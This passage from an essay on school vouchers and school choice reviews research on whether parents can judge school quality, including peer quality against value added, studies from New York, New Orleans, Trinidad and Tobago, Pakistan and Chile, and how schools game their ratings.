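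A voucher fixes the payment for each pupil. If it is worth $10,000 and parents can't add to it, the fee won't fall any further, but a good school still can't cover its costs, while a poor one makes $3,000 per pupil. Raising the voucher to $12,000 would let a good school survive on a surplus of $1,000 per pupil, but a poor one would then make $5,000, which it could spend on advertising or an attractive new building.

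Akerlof's argument therefore implies that competing schools will maintain whatever parents can see and save money on the rest. It doesn't imply that every private school will be bad, and good ones have survived. Families talk to one another, so a school that can't keep order will soon get a bad reputation. The implication is most worrying for credence qualities, because a school's reputation can't reflect what no parent ever finds out. Guarantees help people buying used cars but don't help parents much, because a child's results depend partly on the child.

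### Whether parents should trust non-profit schools more

A buyer who can't check quality might look for a seller with less reason to cheat. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Education*, gives this as a reason for non-profit organisations, which can't legally distribute their surplus to the people who control them. A donor to Oxfam can't see whether the money reached anybody hungry, but at least no shareholder can take it. If Hillcrest is a non-profit school, its head can't hire cheaper teachers and take the savings as a dividend.

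This predicts that parents will favour non-profit schools, and they appear to. Hansmann reports that in 1990 non-profit schools had about 10% of American pupils, for-profit schools about 1% and public schools the other 89%. The 1% is his guess. He asked ten states how many of their private schools were for-profit, and only California kept count. For-profit schools made up 32% of private schools there but had about 10% of the private pupils, because they averaged 46 pupils each.

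Hansmann nevertheless doubts that parents' ignorance explains the pattern. He thinks many parents can evaluate what schools teach and how, and that schools build reputations over time. Non-profit schools also get tax exemptions, a better public image and probably easier accreditation. The ban on distributing profits may have little effect in a small school, whose owner can take the surplus as salary. Some founders apparently set up a non-profit corporation, sold it their own school at a generous price, and kept running the school while the corporation paid them interest on the debt.

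Evidence from other services also counts against the theory. Families can presumably watch over a child's day care more closely than a grandparent's nursing home, so the theory implies that non-profits should be more common in nursing care. In Hansmann's figures, non-profits had 56% of day care places but only 23% of nursing home residents. Surveys had not found worse care at for-profit day care centres than at non-profit ones with the same income per child. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation* (1997) raises the question of why non-profits are common in education but not in car repair, when customers may find both equally hard to judge. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy.

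Parents who choose a non-profit school for reassurance may also get one that responds slowly to demand. Hansmann found fairly clear evidence that non-profits in services such as health and education are slow to expand when demand rises, partly because they can't raise money from shareholders. They are also slow to shrink, because they can keep operating indefinitely without earning a return on their buildings. If Hillcrest teaches mathematics very well and has 300 applicants for its 60 places, it may still stay the same size. A for-profit chain would be more eager to open another branch, but also to save money where parents can't see. Hansmann mentions two companies that had tried to build such chains in the 1990s, possibly in the hope that vouchers were coming.

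### How a few informed families could protect the rest

The best reply to these worries is that most parents don't need to be good judges of schools. A shop that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to offer everyone the quality that keeps the careful ones. Economists call informed buyers who are ready to switch "marginal consumers", because sellers compete for their business. Buyers in ordinary markets aren't especially careful. According to an FTC review of research on shopping, people usually visit only a few stores and rarely consult independent sources, except for the most expensive purchases.

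Teske, Schneider and colleagues (1993), in *Establishing The Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory*, examined a similar puzzle about local government. In the economist Charles Tiebout's theory, towns compete for residents through their services and taxes. Some studies had found that regions with many small governments provided services more efficiently, while others had found that most residents knew very little about what their own town offered. Both findings can be right if a minority, such as people about to move, compare towns carefully and the towns compete to attract them.

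Suppose that 40 of Elm Street's 400 families follow its teaching closely, and that each has one child. They will leave unless the school adds small-group mathematics lessons, which cost $250,000 a year. If they leave and the full $10,000 goes with each child, Elm Street loses $400,000, so adding the lessons saves it $150,000. The children of the other 360 families get the lessons too, although their parents hadn't noticed any problem. On the same terms, even 26 informed families would be enough to make the lessons worth adding.

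This threat protects the other children only if the school can't serve the informed families separately. If the principal can put their 40 children in two special classes with the best teacher for $80,000, doing so is much cheaper than helping every child. Schools sort children into classes all the time, whereas a restaurant can't easily cook well only for the diners who know about food.

For their choices to help other families, the informed families also have to want the same things from a school. Kasman and Loeb (2012) point out that competition may push schools towards sports teams or after-school childcare if families prefer them. Even families who care about mathematics may disagree. If the informed families want advanced algebra for children who are already ahead, the school can satisfy them and still teach fractions badly.

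Finally, the informed families must be able to tell that quality fell. They may notice that a new teacher can't explain fractions, but not that the school has become 5 points worse than Hillcrest at teaching their own child, because no family ever sees how the same child would have done at both schools. A few expert customers can protect the others when the product is an experience good, but a credence good may have no expert customers.

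Even when these conditions hold, losing students may not threaten a school that has a waiting list. Education Week (1997) reported that 2,000 children had applied for 160 first-year places at a San Francisco high school. The school could easily have replaced any students who left.

### What parents knew in four school districts

In *Choosing Schools*, Schneider, Teske and Marschall (2000) interviewed more than 1,600 parents to learn how they behaved when they could choose among public schools. They matched a city district that offered choice with a similar one that didn't, and did the same for two suburban districts. The city district with choice was East Harlem's District 4, which Chubb and Moe and their critic Liebman had each claimed as support for their arguments.

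In their results, parents of lower social and economic status put more weight on solid academic basics than better-educated parents did, contrary to the assumption that poorer parents don't care about academic standards. But they had more trouble finding out which schools taught the basics well. Better-off parents gathered information more efficiently and had more useful people to discuss schools with.

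Schneider and colleagues also found that District 4's schools had improved without harming the traditional neighbourhood schools. We would expect this if competition for some families helped the others. It is the most encouraging evidence here for the marginal-consumer argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of informed parents, since District 4 also gave teachers unusual freedom. None of the four districts used vouchers, and Schneider and colleagues call many of the benefits of choice real but limited.

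Their interviews also raise a difficulty for the argument. If better-off parents are better informed but care less about academic basics, a school that competes for informed parents may neglect what poorer parents want most. The argument could also fail if the keenest parents leave first, as Hirschman feared. Schneider and colleagues describe how such parents might gather in a few alternative schools, and the ordinary schools might then have so few informed families that the risk of losing them would put little pressure on the schools to improve. The District 4 results suggest that this need not happen, though they come from only one district.

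### What voters know

Comparing parents with a perfectly informed inspector would be unfair, because elected control of schools depends on voters, who may know even less than parents do. Kelly notes in *Information Effects in Politics and Public Policy* that surveys suggest most voters are poorly informed. Achen and Bartels (2006) argue in *It Feels Like We're Thinking* that voters often rationalise instead of weighing up the candidates.

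Voters have less reason to learn about schools than parents who can choose one. A mother who spends a weekend comparing schools can act on what she finds, and her own child benefits. If she spends the weekend studying the school board's record instead, she can cast one vote among perhaps 20,000, which almost certainly won't change who wins. She may know one school well, but the board runs others she has never visited. She also can't see how a different board would have done.

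Better information doesn't always improve democratic control either. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita use formal models to show that politicians adapt to what voters know, sometimes in ways that leave voters worse off. For example, if voters followed mathematics scores, a school board might raise those scores by cutting science, which voters couldn't see. Schools competing for parents could do the same.

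One advantage of elected government over parents acting alone is that voters don't have to judge the teaching themselves. A state can test every pupil, follow them from year to year and hire statisticians to estimate each school's value added. But voters may fail to make officials act on the results. If the state publishes the figures, parents can use them too, although *Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (2026) warns that many newly informed families may then compete for places at the same schools.

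A 2006 commentary in Education Week argued for dividing accountability between parents and government. It said that low-income parents showed excellent common sense in choosing schools, and that parents in general could reward schools for the less tangible things they valued. Government would still hold schools to account for test scores, graduation rates and later success. The state would therefore make some of the judgements that parents are worst placed to make. But this wouldn't help much with moral formation, since a state test can't show how a school affected a child's character, and many parents wouldn't want officials to decide what a good character is.

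## Choosing schools by proxies

Parents can't observe a school's value added, but they can see which children go there and look up their test scores. Economists therefore worry that parents judge a school by its peer quality, meaning the prior attainment or background of its pupils, rather than by its teaching.

Parents could have two reasons for choosing a school with strong pupils. One mother prefers strong peers because she wants her son to have hard-working friends, and she would prefer them even if she knew the school's teaching was ordinary. Another mother assumes that a school full of strong pupils must teach well. She is using peer quality as a proxy, a visible stand-in for the quality she cares about, as a chatbot user might treat a confident answer as a correct one. Both mothers put the same school first, so their choices don't show which reason each one has. Reliable figures on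 value added might change the second mother's mind but not the first's.

A parent might also think that strong classmates help a child learn, perhaps because the teacher can move faster. If the parent is right, this help is part of what the school adds, and a parent who chooses the school for that reason is choosing it for learning.

### Strong pupils and weak teaching

Researchers usually measure test results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. About two thirds of pupils typically score within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose a town has two schools, with results measured from the average pupil and value added from the average school:

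| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupils' level on arrival** | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| **Value added** | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| **Average result** | +0.5 | 0.0 |

Parents who see only the average results will prefer School A, although their own child would finish 0.3 standard deviations lower there than at School B.

School B could raise its average result by 0.1 by teaching better or by recruiting better pupils. In a year group of 100, it would only have to replace ten pupils who arrive at −0.5 with ten who arrive at +0.5. Parents who look only at average results will reward both changes equally, and an entrance test may be quicker and cheaper than finding better teachers. But recruiting does little for the other 90 pupils, and the ten who were replaced will lower the average at some other school.

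These parents still give School B some reason to teach better, since better teaching also raises its average. Parents in New York City seem to have given their schools less reason to do so.

### New York's ranked lists

New York pupils apply to public high schools by ranking up to 12 programmes. In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (2017), Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues studied the rankings of about 270,000 pupils who were in eighth grade between 2003–04 and 2006–07.

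The lists are good evidence of what families want because of how the city assigns places. Each pupil first applies to the programme at the top of their list. The programme provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects those it has no room for, who then apply to their next choice and can displace lower-priority applicants there. This continues until no pupil has another application to make. A pupil rejected by their first choice loses no priority at their second, so families gain nothing by hiding their real preferences. A family limited to 12 choices might leave out schools it has little chance of getting into, but 72% of pupils listed fewer than 12.

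Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues first used the lists to estimate how popular each of 316 schools was, adjusting for families' preference for schools close to home. They did this separately for 360 groups of pupils, defined by borough, sex, race, income and earlier test scores.

They then estimated each school's effectiveness, their term for value added. They first compared pupils at different schools who had similar backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. But two such pupils can still differ in ambition, which may affect both which school they attend and how well they do. To account for such differences, the researchers turned to the lists, since two pupils who live in the same area and rank the same schools in the same order probably resemble each other in ways that school records miss. Few lists matched exactly, so the researchers used a statistical model to infer each pupil's tastes from the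 list and adjusted the results for those tastes.

Some schools had used random numbers to choose between applicants with equal priority, which allowed a check on these estimates. Across 124 such lotteries, the estimates predicted almost exactly how much winning a place changed pupils' mathematics scores on average. Predictions from schools' raw average scores were much too large. But the check could have missed modest errors, because most lotteries moved pupils between schools of similar estimated effectiveness.

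Finally, the researchers compared popularity with peer quality and effectiveness in mathematics. The table shows the change in a school's popularity associated with a one standard deviation increase in each of the other two measures. All three are measured in standard deviations across schools.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer quality** | +0.41 | +0.44 |
| **Effectiveness** | +0.22 | −0.05 |

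More effective schools were more popular, but only because they also had stronger pupils. They were no more popular than less effective schools with similar pupils (the estimate of −0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero). Schools with stronger pupils were much more popular than equally effective schools with weaker pupils.

In New York, better pupils raised a school's popularity, but better teaching did not, even when it raised the school's average results by the same amount. If parents had gone by average results, both should have raised popularity equally. Parents may have been going by what they knew of a school's pupils rather than by its published results.

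The pattern hardly changed from year to year. No group of families favoured effective schools once the researchers accounted for peer quality, which mattered most to the families of high-achieving pupils. Parents also didn't favour schools that were especially good for children like their own.

The results were less consistent when the researchers estimated schools' effects on four other outcomes: a practice college-entrance test, high school graduation, college attendance and the later earnings typical of the college a pupil attended. With peer quality held constant, the link between popularity and effectiveness ranged from −0.17 to +0.13 across these outcomes, and the figures at both extremes were larger than chance would easily explain. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic relationship. This is reasonable, since the signs disagree, but at least two of the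 individual outcomes do appear to show a relationship.

*Good Principals or Good Peers?* (2006), by the economist Jesse Rothstein, had already cast doubt on the idea that parents choose effective schools. Rothstein studied families who choose a school by choosing where to live. If families look for effective schools, better-off families should be able to get into them more easily in areas with many school districts. Their children's advantage in test scores should then be larger in those areas than family background alone would explain. According to Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues, the patterns across districts didn't fit a model in which parents mainly want effective schools. Rothstein's test was less direct than the New York study, because he had to infer what parents wanted from where pupils ended up, whereas the New York researchers could see how families ranked schools.

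### Why popular schools still taught better

New York families who chose by peer quality did get somewhat better teaching, because schools with stronger pupils tended to be more effective (the correlation was 0.59). A school one standard deviation above average in peer quality raised mathematics scores by about 0.14 standard deviations more than the average school. This may be because strong classmates helped everyone learn, or because strong pupils went to schools that already had better teachers.

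Parents who had no better measure of teaching could thus reasonably use peer quality as a proxy. At the time, the city's school directory listed exam pass rates and graduation rates, but its annual reports didn't show how much pupils had improved. The researchers therefore don't conclude that parents were irrational or didn't care about teaching.

But schools with similar pupils varied widely in effectiveness, and the proxy missed these differences. Pupils' first choices raised mathematics scores by 0.07 standard deviations on average, compared with the average school. If families had ranked the schools in their borough by effectiveness, their first choices would have raised scores by 0.43. Those schools would also have suited the individual pupils better, bringing the total difference to more than half a standard deviation.

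This is what one family could gain if everyone else's choices stayed the same. Not all the city's pupils could attend the most effective schools, and those schools might become less effective if their pupils changed.

### Competing for better pupils

If New York is typical, a school can attract more applicants by recruiting stronger pupils, but not by improving its teaching. This is true whether parents use peer quality as a proxy or value it for its own sake. Schools can't all benefit from competing for strong pupils, because a city has a limited number of them.

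The economists W. Bentley MacLeod and Miguel Urquiola modeled such competition in *Reputation and School Competition* (2015). Employers in the model can't observe a graduate's skill perfectly, so they rely partly on the school's reputation, which depends on how skilled its graduates are. A family can therefore gain from a school with able pupils even if it teaches no better than others, because employers will judge the child partly by the school's reputation. If schools can't choose their pupils, they have to earn a reputation by teaching well, and competition works roughly as Friedman hoped, but otherwise they can earn one by admitting able pupils. As Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues report, MacLeod and Urquiola argue that restricting schools' ability to select pupils may make competition more efficient.

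Chubb and Moe wanted schools to select students freely, so that each school could pursue its own mission. Both arguments may be right, in which case a voucher programme has to choose between letting schools be distinctive and making them compete by teaching.

New York offers some signs that schools do respond by selecting pupils. After the city introduced the new application system in 2003, the share of programmes that screened applicants on criteria such as grades and test scores rose from 36.8% to 40.3% in two years. Beacon High School in Manhattan had filled half its places by lottery, but switched to using test results, interviews and essays. Between 2005 and 2012, the number of programmes that gave priority to pupils who came to an open house or school fair rose from 106 to 210. This priority favours families with time to attend. But we don't know how admissions would have changed without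 the new system, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Football and after-school care in New Orleans

Harris and Larsen (2017), in *The Identification of Schooling Preferences*, reached a different conclusion about value added in New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, almost all of the city's public schools became charter schools, and families could rank up to eight schools from across the city when they applied. Harris and Larsen studied the 2013 applications of about 31,000 pupils. They also had a local guide for parents that described each school in detail, including its sports, music and hours.

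The table shows how various features changed the odds that a family would rank a school first, with the other features held constant.

| | Primary and middle schools | High schools |
|---|---|---|
| **State rating one letter grade higher** | +29% | +28% |
| **One mile farther from home** | −28% | −11% |
| **Band or football** | +9% | +27% |
| **A school name from before the hurricane** | +3% | +77% |
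| **Paid after-school care** | +25% | Not included |

The state rating depended mostly on average test scores, and among schools with the same rating, families also favoured those with higher value added. A primary school whose value added was 0.2 standard deviations higher had about 14% better odds of being ranked first. If two schools have the same average results, the one that adds more must have started with weaker pupils, so we would expect parents who care only about peer quality to prefer the other one. The comparison with New York is imperfect, though, because Harris and Larsen held the state rating constant and didn't measure peer quality separately.

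They suspect that earlier researchers missed parents' demand for good teaching because they knew too little about what else schools offered. If the high schools with the best football teams have mediocre teaching, parents who want both good football and good teaching may pick those schools, and a researcher who has no data on football will conclude that these parents don't care about teaching.

When Harris and Larsen's model included only distance, the state rating and value added, families seemed to avoid high schools with high value added. An increase of one standard deviation in value added cut a school's odds of being ranked first by about 60%. When the model also included other school features, the same increase more than doubled those odds.

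Such a large reversal is reason to doubt both results. The study covered only 15 high schools in the city, and the fuller calculation used 12 features that differed between schools, which is a lot to separate with so few schools. In one variant, the same increase in value added multiplied the odds by 15. The result for primary and middle schools is more trustworthy because it comes from 50 schools, and families favoured value added with or without the extra features in the calculation.

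The New York researchers had considered the same problem. They found that parents preferred schools with fewer violent incidents and more teachers with master's degrees, but including these features in the analysis didn't change their conclusion. They also thought it implausible that less effective schools would have more of something parents liked. But a football team or a famous old name might appeal to parents and be more common at less effective schools, and the researchers checked neither feature.

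Harris and Larsen also found that families with another child already in the school system gave more weight to value added, as we would expect if parents learn about teaching through experience. Harris and Larsen attribute this to better information, but these families may just be fond of a school they had already chosen.

### Trinidad and Tobago

*What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) uses data on about 320,000 pupils who applied to public secondary schools in Trinidad and Tobago between 1995 and 2012. At around age 11, they took an entrance exam and listed four schools in order. The education ministry assigned most pupils to schools using an algorithm based only on their scores and lists.

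This made it easier to estimate what each school contributed. Two children might list the same schools and get almost the same score, but one just misses the mark needed for the first choice and goes to the second. Across many such pairs, later differences between the two groups of children probably come from the schools. Beuermann and colleagues followed the pupils through later exams and linked them to records of arrests, births and formal employment, which covered some of them into their early thirties.

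The study found that parents preferred schools that raised scores on the high-stakes exams at the end of secondary school, even among schools with similar peer quality and average results. Parents also wanted strong classmates, and responded more to pupils' scores on entry than to their scores on leaving. But unlike parents in New York, they seemed to recognise good teaching.

One explanation is that the New York estimates contained small errors. If a researcher slightly overestimates a school's effectiveness because its pupils are strong, it becomes hard to separate parents' demand for teaching from their demand for classmates. Beuermann and colleagues show that even a small bias like this can badly distort the result. They consider their own method more reliable because it uses near-random differences in where pupils went to school. The New York estimates agreed well with the lottery results,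 but the lotteries couldn't rule out small errors.

Parents in the two places may also have behaved differently. The exams in Trinidad and Tobago determine access to university and to many public-sector jobs, so families have good reason to learn which schools prepare pupils well for them. New York City has more than 400 high schools, and a family there may never have heard of most of them. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Parents can apparently identify effective schools in some places, but people designing a voucher programme shouldn't assume that they will.

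None of the three studies involved vouchers. Families chose among publicly funded schools, and they might choose differently if private schools were also an option.

### What test scores leave out

A voucher supporter can fairly object that value added in mathematics is a narrow measure of a good school. Parents may care more about keeping their son out of trouble, and a school that does that may not be the one that raises his scores most.

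In Trinidad and Tobago, the schools that most improved exam results were often not the ones that did most to prevent teenage births or raise formal employment. In their 2018 draft, Beuermann and colleagues estimated that moving from a middling school to one better than 85% of schools at preventing teenage arrests would cut a pupil's chance of being arrested as a teenager by 1.4 percentage points. The equivalent move for teenage births would cut the chance of a birth by the same amount. But a school's effect on high-stakes exams was almost unrelated to its effect on births (a correlation of 0.06) and had a slightly negative correlation with its effect on formal employment.

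Beuermann and colleagues found that parents seemed to choose schools that reduced crime and teenage motherhood and increased employment. Parents of low-achieving pupils responded relatively more to these effects, while parents of high-achieving pupils responded relatively more to exam results. A researcher with only test scores might have concluded that the parents of low-achieving pupils chose badly.

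Beuermann and Jackson found that the schools parents preferred in Barbados had stronger pupils but didn't improve test scores in the short run. Yet pupils who attended them completed more education after secondary school and did better as adults on an index that included occupation, earnings and health. This doesn't prove that parents foresaw these benefits, since they may have chosen the schools because of their stronger pupils.

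The objection is weaker against the New York study, which included graduation and college as well as tests. But Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues accept that parents may have been responding to benefits the study didn't measure. Parents wanted safety, among other things, since schools with fewer violent incidents were more popular.

Character and religion are harder to study. Arrest records show something about a child's behaviour but little about whether the child has become honest or kind. American public schools can't offer religious instruction, so the New York and New Orleans lists can't show demand for it. A mother who picks a school for its religion isn't using a proxy, and she may have chosen well by her own standards even if it teaches mathematics badly.

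### What a limited choice can hide

Families' choices can also be misleading when families have few good options. Harris and Larsen found that a New Orleans primary school's odds of being ranked first more than doubled if it was the nearest to home, even after they controlled for distance. Some parents may not have looked much further. Families in the poorest third of neighbourhoods also gave less weight to the state rating. A rating one letter grade higher raised a primary school's odds of being ranked first by 17% in those neighbourhoods, compared with 42% in the richest third.

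Poorer parents are less likely to have a car, and paying for childcare is a bigger sacrifice for them, so we can't infer from their choices that they care less about teaching. Harris and Larsen therefore distinguish between what families want in a school and what it costs them to use it, even when there is no tuition.

A mother who works until half past five might believe that School B teaches better than School A but still put School A first, because it has free after-school care and School B closes at three. A researcher with enough data might work out that she values good teaching, but her choice gives School B a reason to stay open later, not to teach better.

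## School ratings and what better information changes

If parents judge schools by their pupils only because they lack a better measure, publishing one should change their choices. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school assignment, suggests that whether parents value effectiveness may depend on the information they have. Researchers have studied the effects of giving parents more information in North Carolina, Los Angeles, Romania, Pakistan and Chile. The results range from large changes in fees and learning to no visible change.

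### What ratings measure

A quality signal is published or observable information meant to show quality, such as a test score or a rating. The most common fault in school ratings is that they partly measure which pupils a school takes in, as with the two schools whose average results ranked them in the wrong order. Mizala and Urquiola (2007) report in *School Markets* that ranking schools in Chile by test scores comes close to ranking them by their pupils' social background.

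Campos (2026), in *Social Interactions, Information, and Preferences for Schools*, estimated value added and peer quality for schools in Los Angeles. Schools' ranks on the two measures had a correlation of 0.61 across the district, but only 0.24 among the high schools in the mostly poor neighbourhoods he studied. Those high schools tended to be above the district average for value added and below it for peer quality, so a rating based on average scores would underrate them.

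Value-added ratings deal with much of this problem, but luck can distort them badly in small schools. Suppose that schools' true value added has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that luck, such as a bad night's sleep before the test, changes each pupil's measured gain by about 0.6 in either direction. Luck partly cancels out when pupils' gains are averaged, and more so in bigger schools. Suppose also that a state calls schools "outstanding" if they measure above +0.25 and "failing" if they measure below −0.25.

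| | 16 pupils tested | 144 pupils tested |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical error from luck** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Chance of an "outstanding" rating** | 8% | 1% |
| **Chance of a "failing" rating** | 8% | 1% |
| **Share of the variance in ratings that reflects real differences** | 31% | 80% |

The small schools are no better or worse on average, but they appear more often at the top and bottom of the list. Only about one in five of the small "outstanding" schools would get the same rating the next year. The state could average several years of results to reduce the noise, but then parents would take longer to find out that Elm Street had lost its good mathematics teachers.

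Ratings also cover only what somebody has measured. In Trinidad and Tobago, a school's effect on exam results barely predicted its effect on teenage births. The problem may be smaller in Los Angeles, where pupils at schools with high value added also reported less bullying.

### Giving parents the figures

In Charlotte, North Carolina, each child had a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood school, and parents could request up to three public schools. The district gave parents a guide of more than 100 pages, in which each school described its own good points. If parents asked which school was best, the district's advisers were supposed to say that it depended on the child. Test scores were on the district's website, but parents had to look up each school separately.

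In the summer of 2004, federal law required the district to send families at 16 low-performing schools the test results of every school in the district and let them choose again. Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, compared the choices that the families of 6,695 pupils made before and after. In the spring, 11% had asked for a different school. In July, 16% did, and they picked schools with average scores about half a standard deviation higher than their spring choices. But the district had also told these families that their school had missed its federal targets, which might have made them leave even without the test results.

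In 2006, Hastings and Weinstein ran a cleaner test by randomly selecting groups of families to receive a one-page list of the schools open to their child, sorted by average score. Among families whose schools were not under federal sanctions, the list raised the share asking for a school other than the guaranteed one from 31% to about 38%. Families at sanctioned schools already received a longer federal list, and the one-page list had no additional effect on them. In both studies, parents responded more when high-scoring schools were within five miles.

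The Charlotte lists showed average scores, so parents may have used them to find better classmates. Children who attended higher-scoring schools as a result did seem to learn more, although the estimates were only marginally significant.

In Romania, Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues (2023) asked families to judge the value added of the schools in their town. The families' beliefs explained less than a fifth of the real variation. Ainsworth and colleagues then gave randomly selected families estimates of each school's value added. These families chose schools with up to 0.2 standard deviations more value added, and the effect was stronger for low-achieving students. The sample was 3,898 students from 194 middle schools, according to *The Role of Information and Preferences in School Choices in Romania*, a summary by the research network J-PAL.

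But Romanian families could have chosen schools with a full standard deviation more value added. Ainsworth and colleagues estimate that correcting every mistaken belief would close at most a quarter of this gap, because families also cared about classmates and the curriculum. So most of the gap came from parents like the mother who wants strong peers for her son regardless of what she knows about the teaching.

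### Why neighbours mattered in Los Angeles

Campos's experiment had larger effects on families. It covered about 20,000 eighth-graders in 2019 and 2021 whose zones let them choose among two to five nearby high schools. Some parents received a letter ranking those schools by "incoming achievement", others got a ranking by "achievement growth", and others got both rankings. Short videos explained the difference between the two measures without recommending either.

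Campos also varied how many parents at each middle school got letters. At some schools, 70% of parents got information about a given measure, at others 40%, and at the rest none. Where many parents got letters, families put more effective high schools at the top of their lists. Parents at those middle schools who got no letter changed their choices by about as much. Where fewer parents got letters, Campos found no average change, even among those who got one.

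His explanation is that parents need to discuss such figures with each other before they trust them enough to act. In a separate online survey, 70% of parents said that discussing information from the district with other parents made them more likely to trust it or be influenced by it. These discussions can also mislead parents. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of how school assignment works in practice, found parents complaining online that better-off families dismissed good schools because of stereotypes about race and class.

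Parents in Los Angeles were fairly accurate about their schools on average, though they tended to underrate the teaching and overrate the pupils. Campos therefore thinks the letters worked mostly by making parents give more weight to effectiveness, and much less by correcting their beliefs. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on the assumption that parents fully believed the letters they got.

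The pupils seem to have benefited. At the middle schools with many letters, college enrolment among the 2019 group rose by four percentage points, or about a tenth. The 2021 group later did better in English and reported being happier at school. (Campos gives conflicting accounts of test scores where fewer parents got letters.)

Campos goes too far in suggesting that most of the earlier evidence for parents' preference for strong peers may reflect poor information. About nine in ten pupils in these zones were Hispanic and about as many were poor, so parents had less reason than New Yorkers to choose between schools by race or income. Even parents who received no information cared more about effectiveness than about peers. In Romania, parents still preferred strong peers after they received better information. Los Angeles parents could also act on what they learned, because falling enrolment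 had left many schools with empty places, and about three quarters of applicants were certain to get their first choice.

### When schools respond as well

Moving a child to a better school helps that child, but market accountability requires schools to change. Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017), in *Report Cards*, tested whether schools did so in 112 villages in Pakistan's Punjab province. A typical village had about four public and three private schools, and few children went to school outside it. The private schools set their own fees with little regulation.

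The researchers tested about 12,000 third graders. In half the villages, chosen at random, they gave each family a report card with the child's scores on one page and the average scores of every school in the village on the other. The schools got the results too. Everyone knew that the researchers would test again the following year, so schools had time and a reason to improve.

A year later, average scores in the report-card villages were 0.11 standard deviations higher than in the others, private school fees were 17% lower, and primary enrolment was about 3 percentage points higher. Children who had started at low-scoring private schools gained 0.31 standard deviations, while those at high-scoring private schools gained nothing. Some of the worst private schools closed. But few children switched schools, and the gains were just as large among those who stayed.

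High fees had been serving as a signal of quality, which is why fees fell even as schools improved. Suppose that a good school costs $100 per pupil to run and a bad one costs $60. A bad school could charge the good school's fee and hope that nobody noticed. If half the parents would notice and leave, the good school has to charge at least $140 before parents can trust its price. At $140, an honest school makes $40 per pupil. A cheat makes $80 per pupil but has only half as many pupils, so it gains nothing by cheating. At any lower fee, cheating would be more profitable than honesty.

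Now suppose report cards raise the share of parents who would notice to 80%. The lowest fee that deters cheating falls to $110, because an honest school then makes $10 per pupil, while a cheating school makes $50 per pupil but has only a fifth as many pupils. Good schools can therefore charge less and still be believed. Consistent with this account, fees fell most at the private schools that had scored highest.

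Public schools in the villages charged no fees and rarely closed, yet their pupils gained about 0.09 standard deviations, a result of borderline statistical significance. Andrabi and colleagues found that parents had more contact with schools after the report cards, and they suspect that complaints put pressure on public school teachers. If so, the report cards strengthened voice as well as the threat of exit.

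Third grades averaged only 14 pupils in the private schools and 20 in the public ones, so luck must have affected many of the published averages. The averages also reflected raw scores, not measures of value added. Parents and schools still found them useful, perhaps because they had so little information before.

### An award that changed little

Chile would seem an even better place for information to work. It introduced a national voucher system in 1981, and about 90% of its schools were taking vouchers when Mizala and Urquiola studied them. Since 1996 the government has given awards to schools that do well compared with others serving similar pupils. It ranks schools within more than a hundred groups, mostly on test scores and changes in those scores, and gives awards from the top down until the winners account for about a quarter of their group's enrolment. A national newspaper publishes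 the winners' names, and some towns hang banners outside the winning schools.

Mizala and Urquiola compared schools that had narrowly won an award with schools that had narrowly missed one. Over five rounds of awards, they found no consistent effect on enrolment, fees or the kinds of families that winning schools attracted. Parents may not have noticed the awards, may have already known which schools were good, or may have cared more about other things, such as distance or classmates.

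The study's design is another reason for caution. A school just above the award line is hardly better than one just below it, so a sensible parent who knew this would ignore the award. The study is therefore good evidence that the award had little effect, but weaker evidence that Chilean parents don't care how effective a school is. *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (Allende, Gallego and Neilson, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which Chilean families given personalised information chose schools with higher scores and higher value added, even though these tended to cost more and be farther away.

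How families got the information probably explains much of the difference between the two Chilean results. Families in the trial received information tailored to their own choice of elementary school. With the award, the government announced only which schools had won, and newspapers already printed every school's scores. Andrabi and colleagues similarly argue that their report cards gave whole villages a comparison they had never had, while the Chilean award added one more signal about some schools to a market that already had plenty.

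### Better ratings without better teaching

A school that gains pupils from a good rating has a reason to raise that rating in the easiest way it can. Suppose the state mathematics test that Elm Street's pupils take always includes fractions and never geometry. The school can drop geometry and spend the time on fractions, and both its average score and its measured value added will rise. *Assessments in Education* (2022) points out that teaching to the test in general has this effect. Value-added ratings correct for the pupils a school enrols but not for coaching. AI companies can coach their models for leaderboards in much the same way.

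Schools can also encourage weak pupils to stay at home on test day. Some teachers cheat. A school that gives both the starting and final tests can raise its value-added score by letting pupils do badly on the first.

Sweden, which has had a national voucher system since 1992, shows how a market can reward a misleading signal. Swedish teachers grade their own pupils, and those grades count towards admission to upper secondary school and university. In a 2017 study, the economists Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich and Jonas Vlachos compared the marks schools gave their own pupils on national tests with the marks outside examiners later gave the same tests. Upper secondary schools run by private organisations marked their pupils about 0.14 standard deviations more generously than municipal schools did.

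Better information might not stop schools from inflating grades. Parents who learn that a school marks generously may choose it because their children will have a better chance of getting into university, at the expense of applicants from stricter schools. Having someone outside the school mark the tests would remove the temptation to inflate grades, whereas giving parents more choice could increase it.

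Marketing is a cheaper and legal way to attract families. If Hillcrest spends $50,000 on a mathematics tutor, parents may not notice the difference for years, but they will notice an impressive open day within the month. In Los Angeles, schools produced promotional videos, while figures on pupils' improvement were hard to find on a district web page. The Charlotte guide consisted mostly of schools praising themselves. Such material can be accurate but useless for comparing schools, because no school has a reason to mention what it does badly.

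### Testing rules for voucher schools

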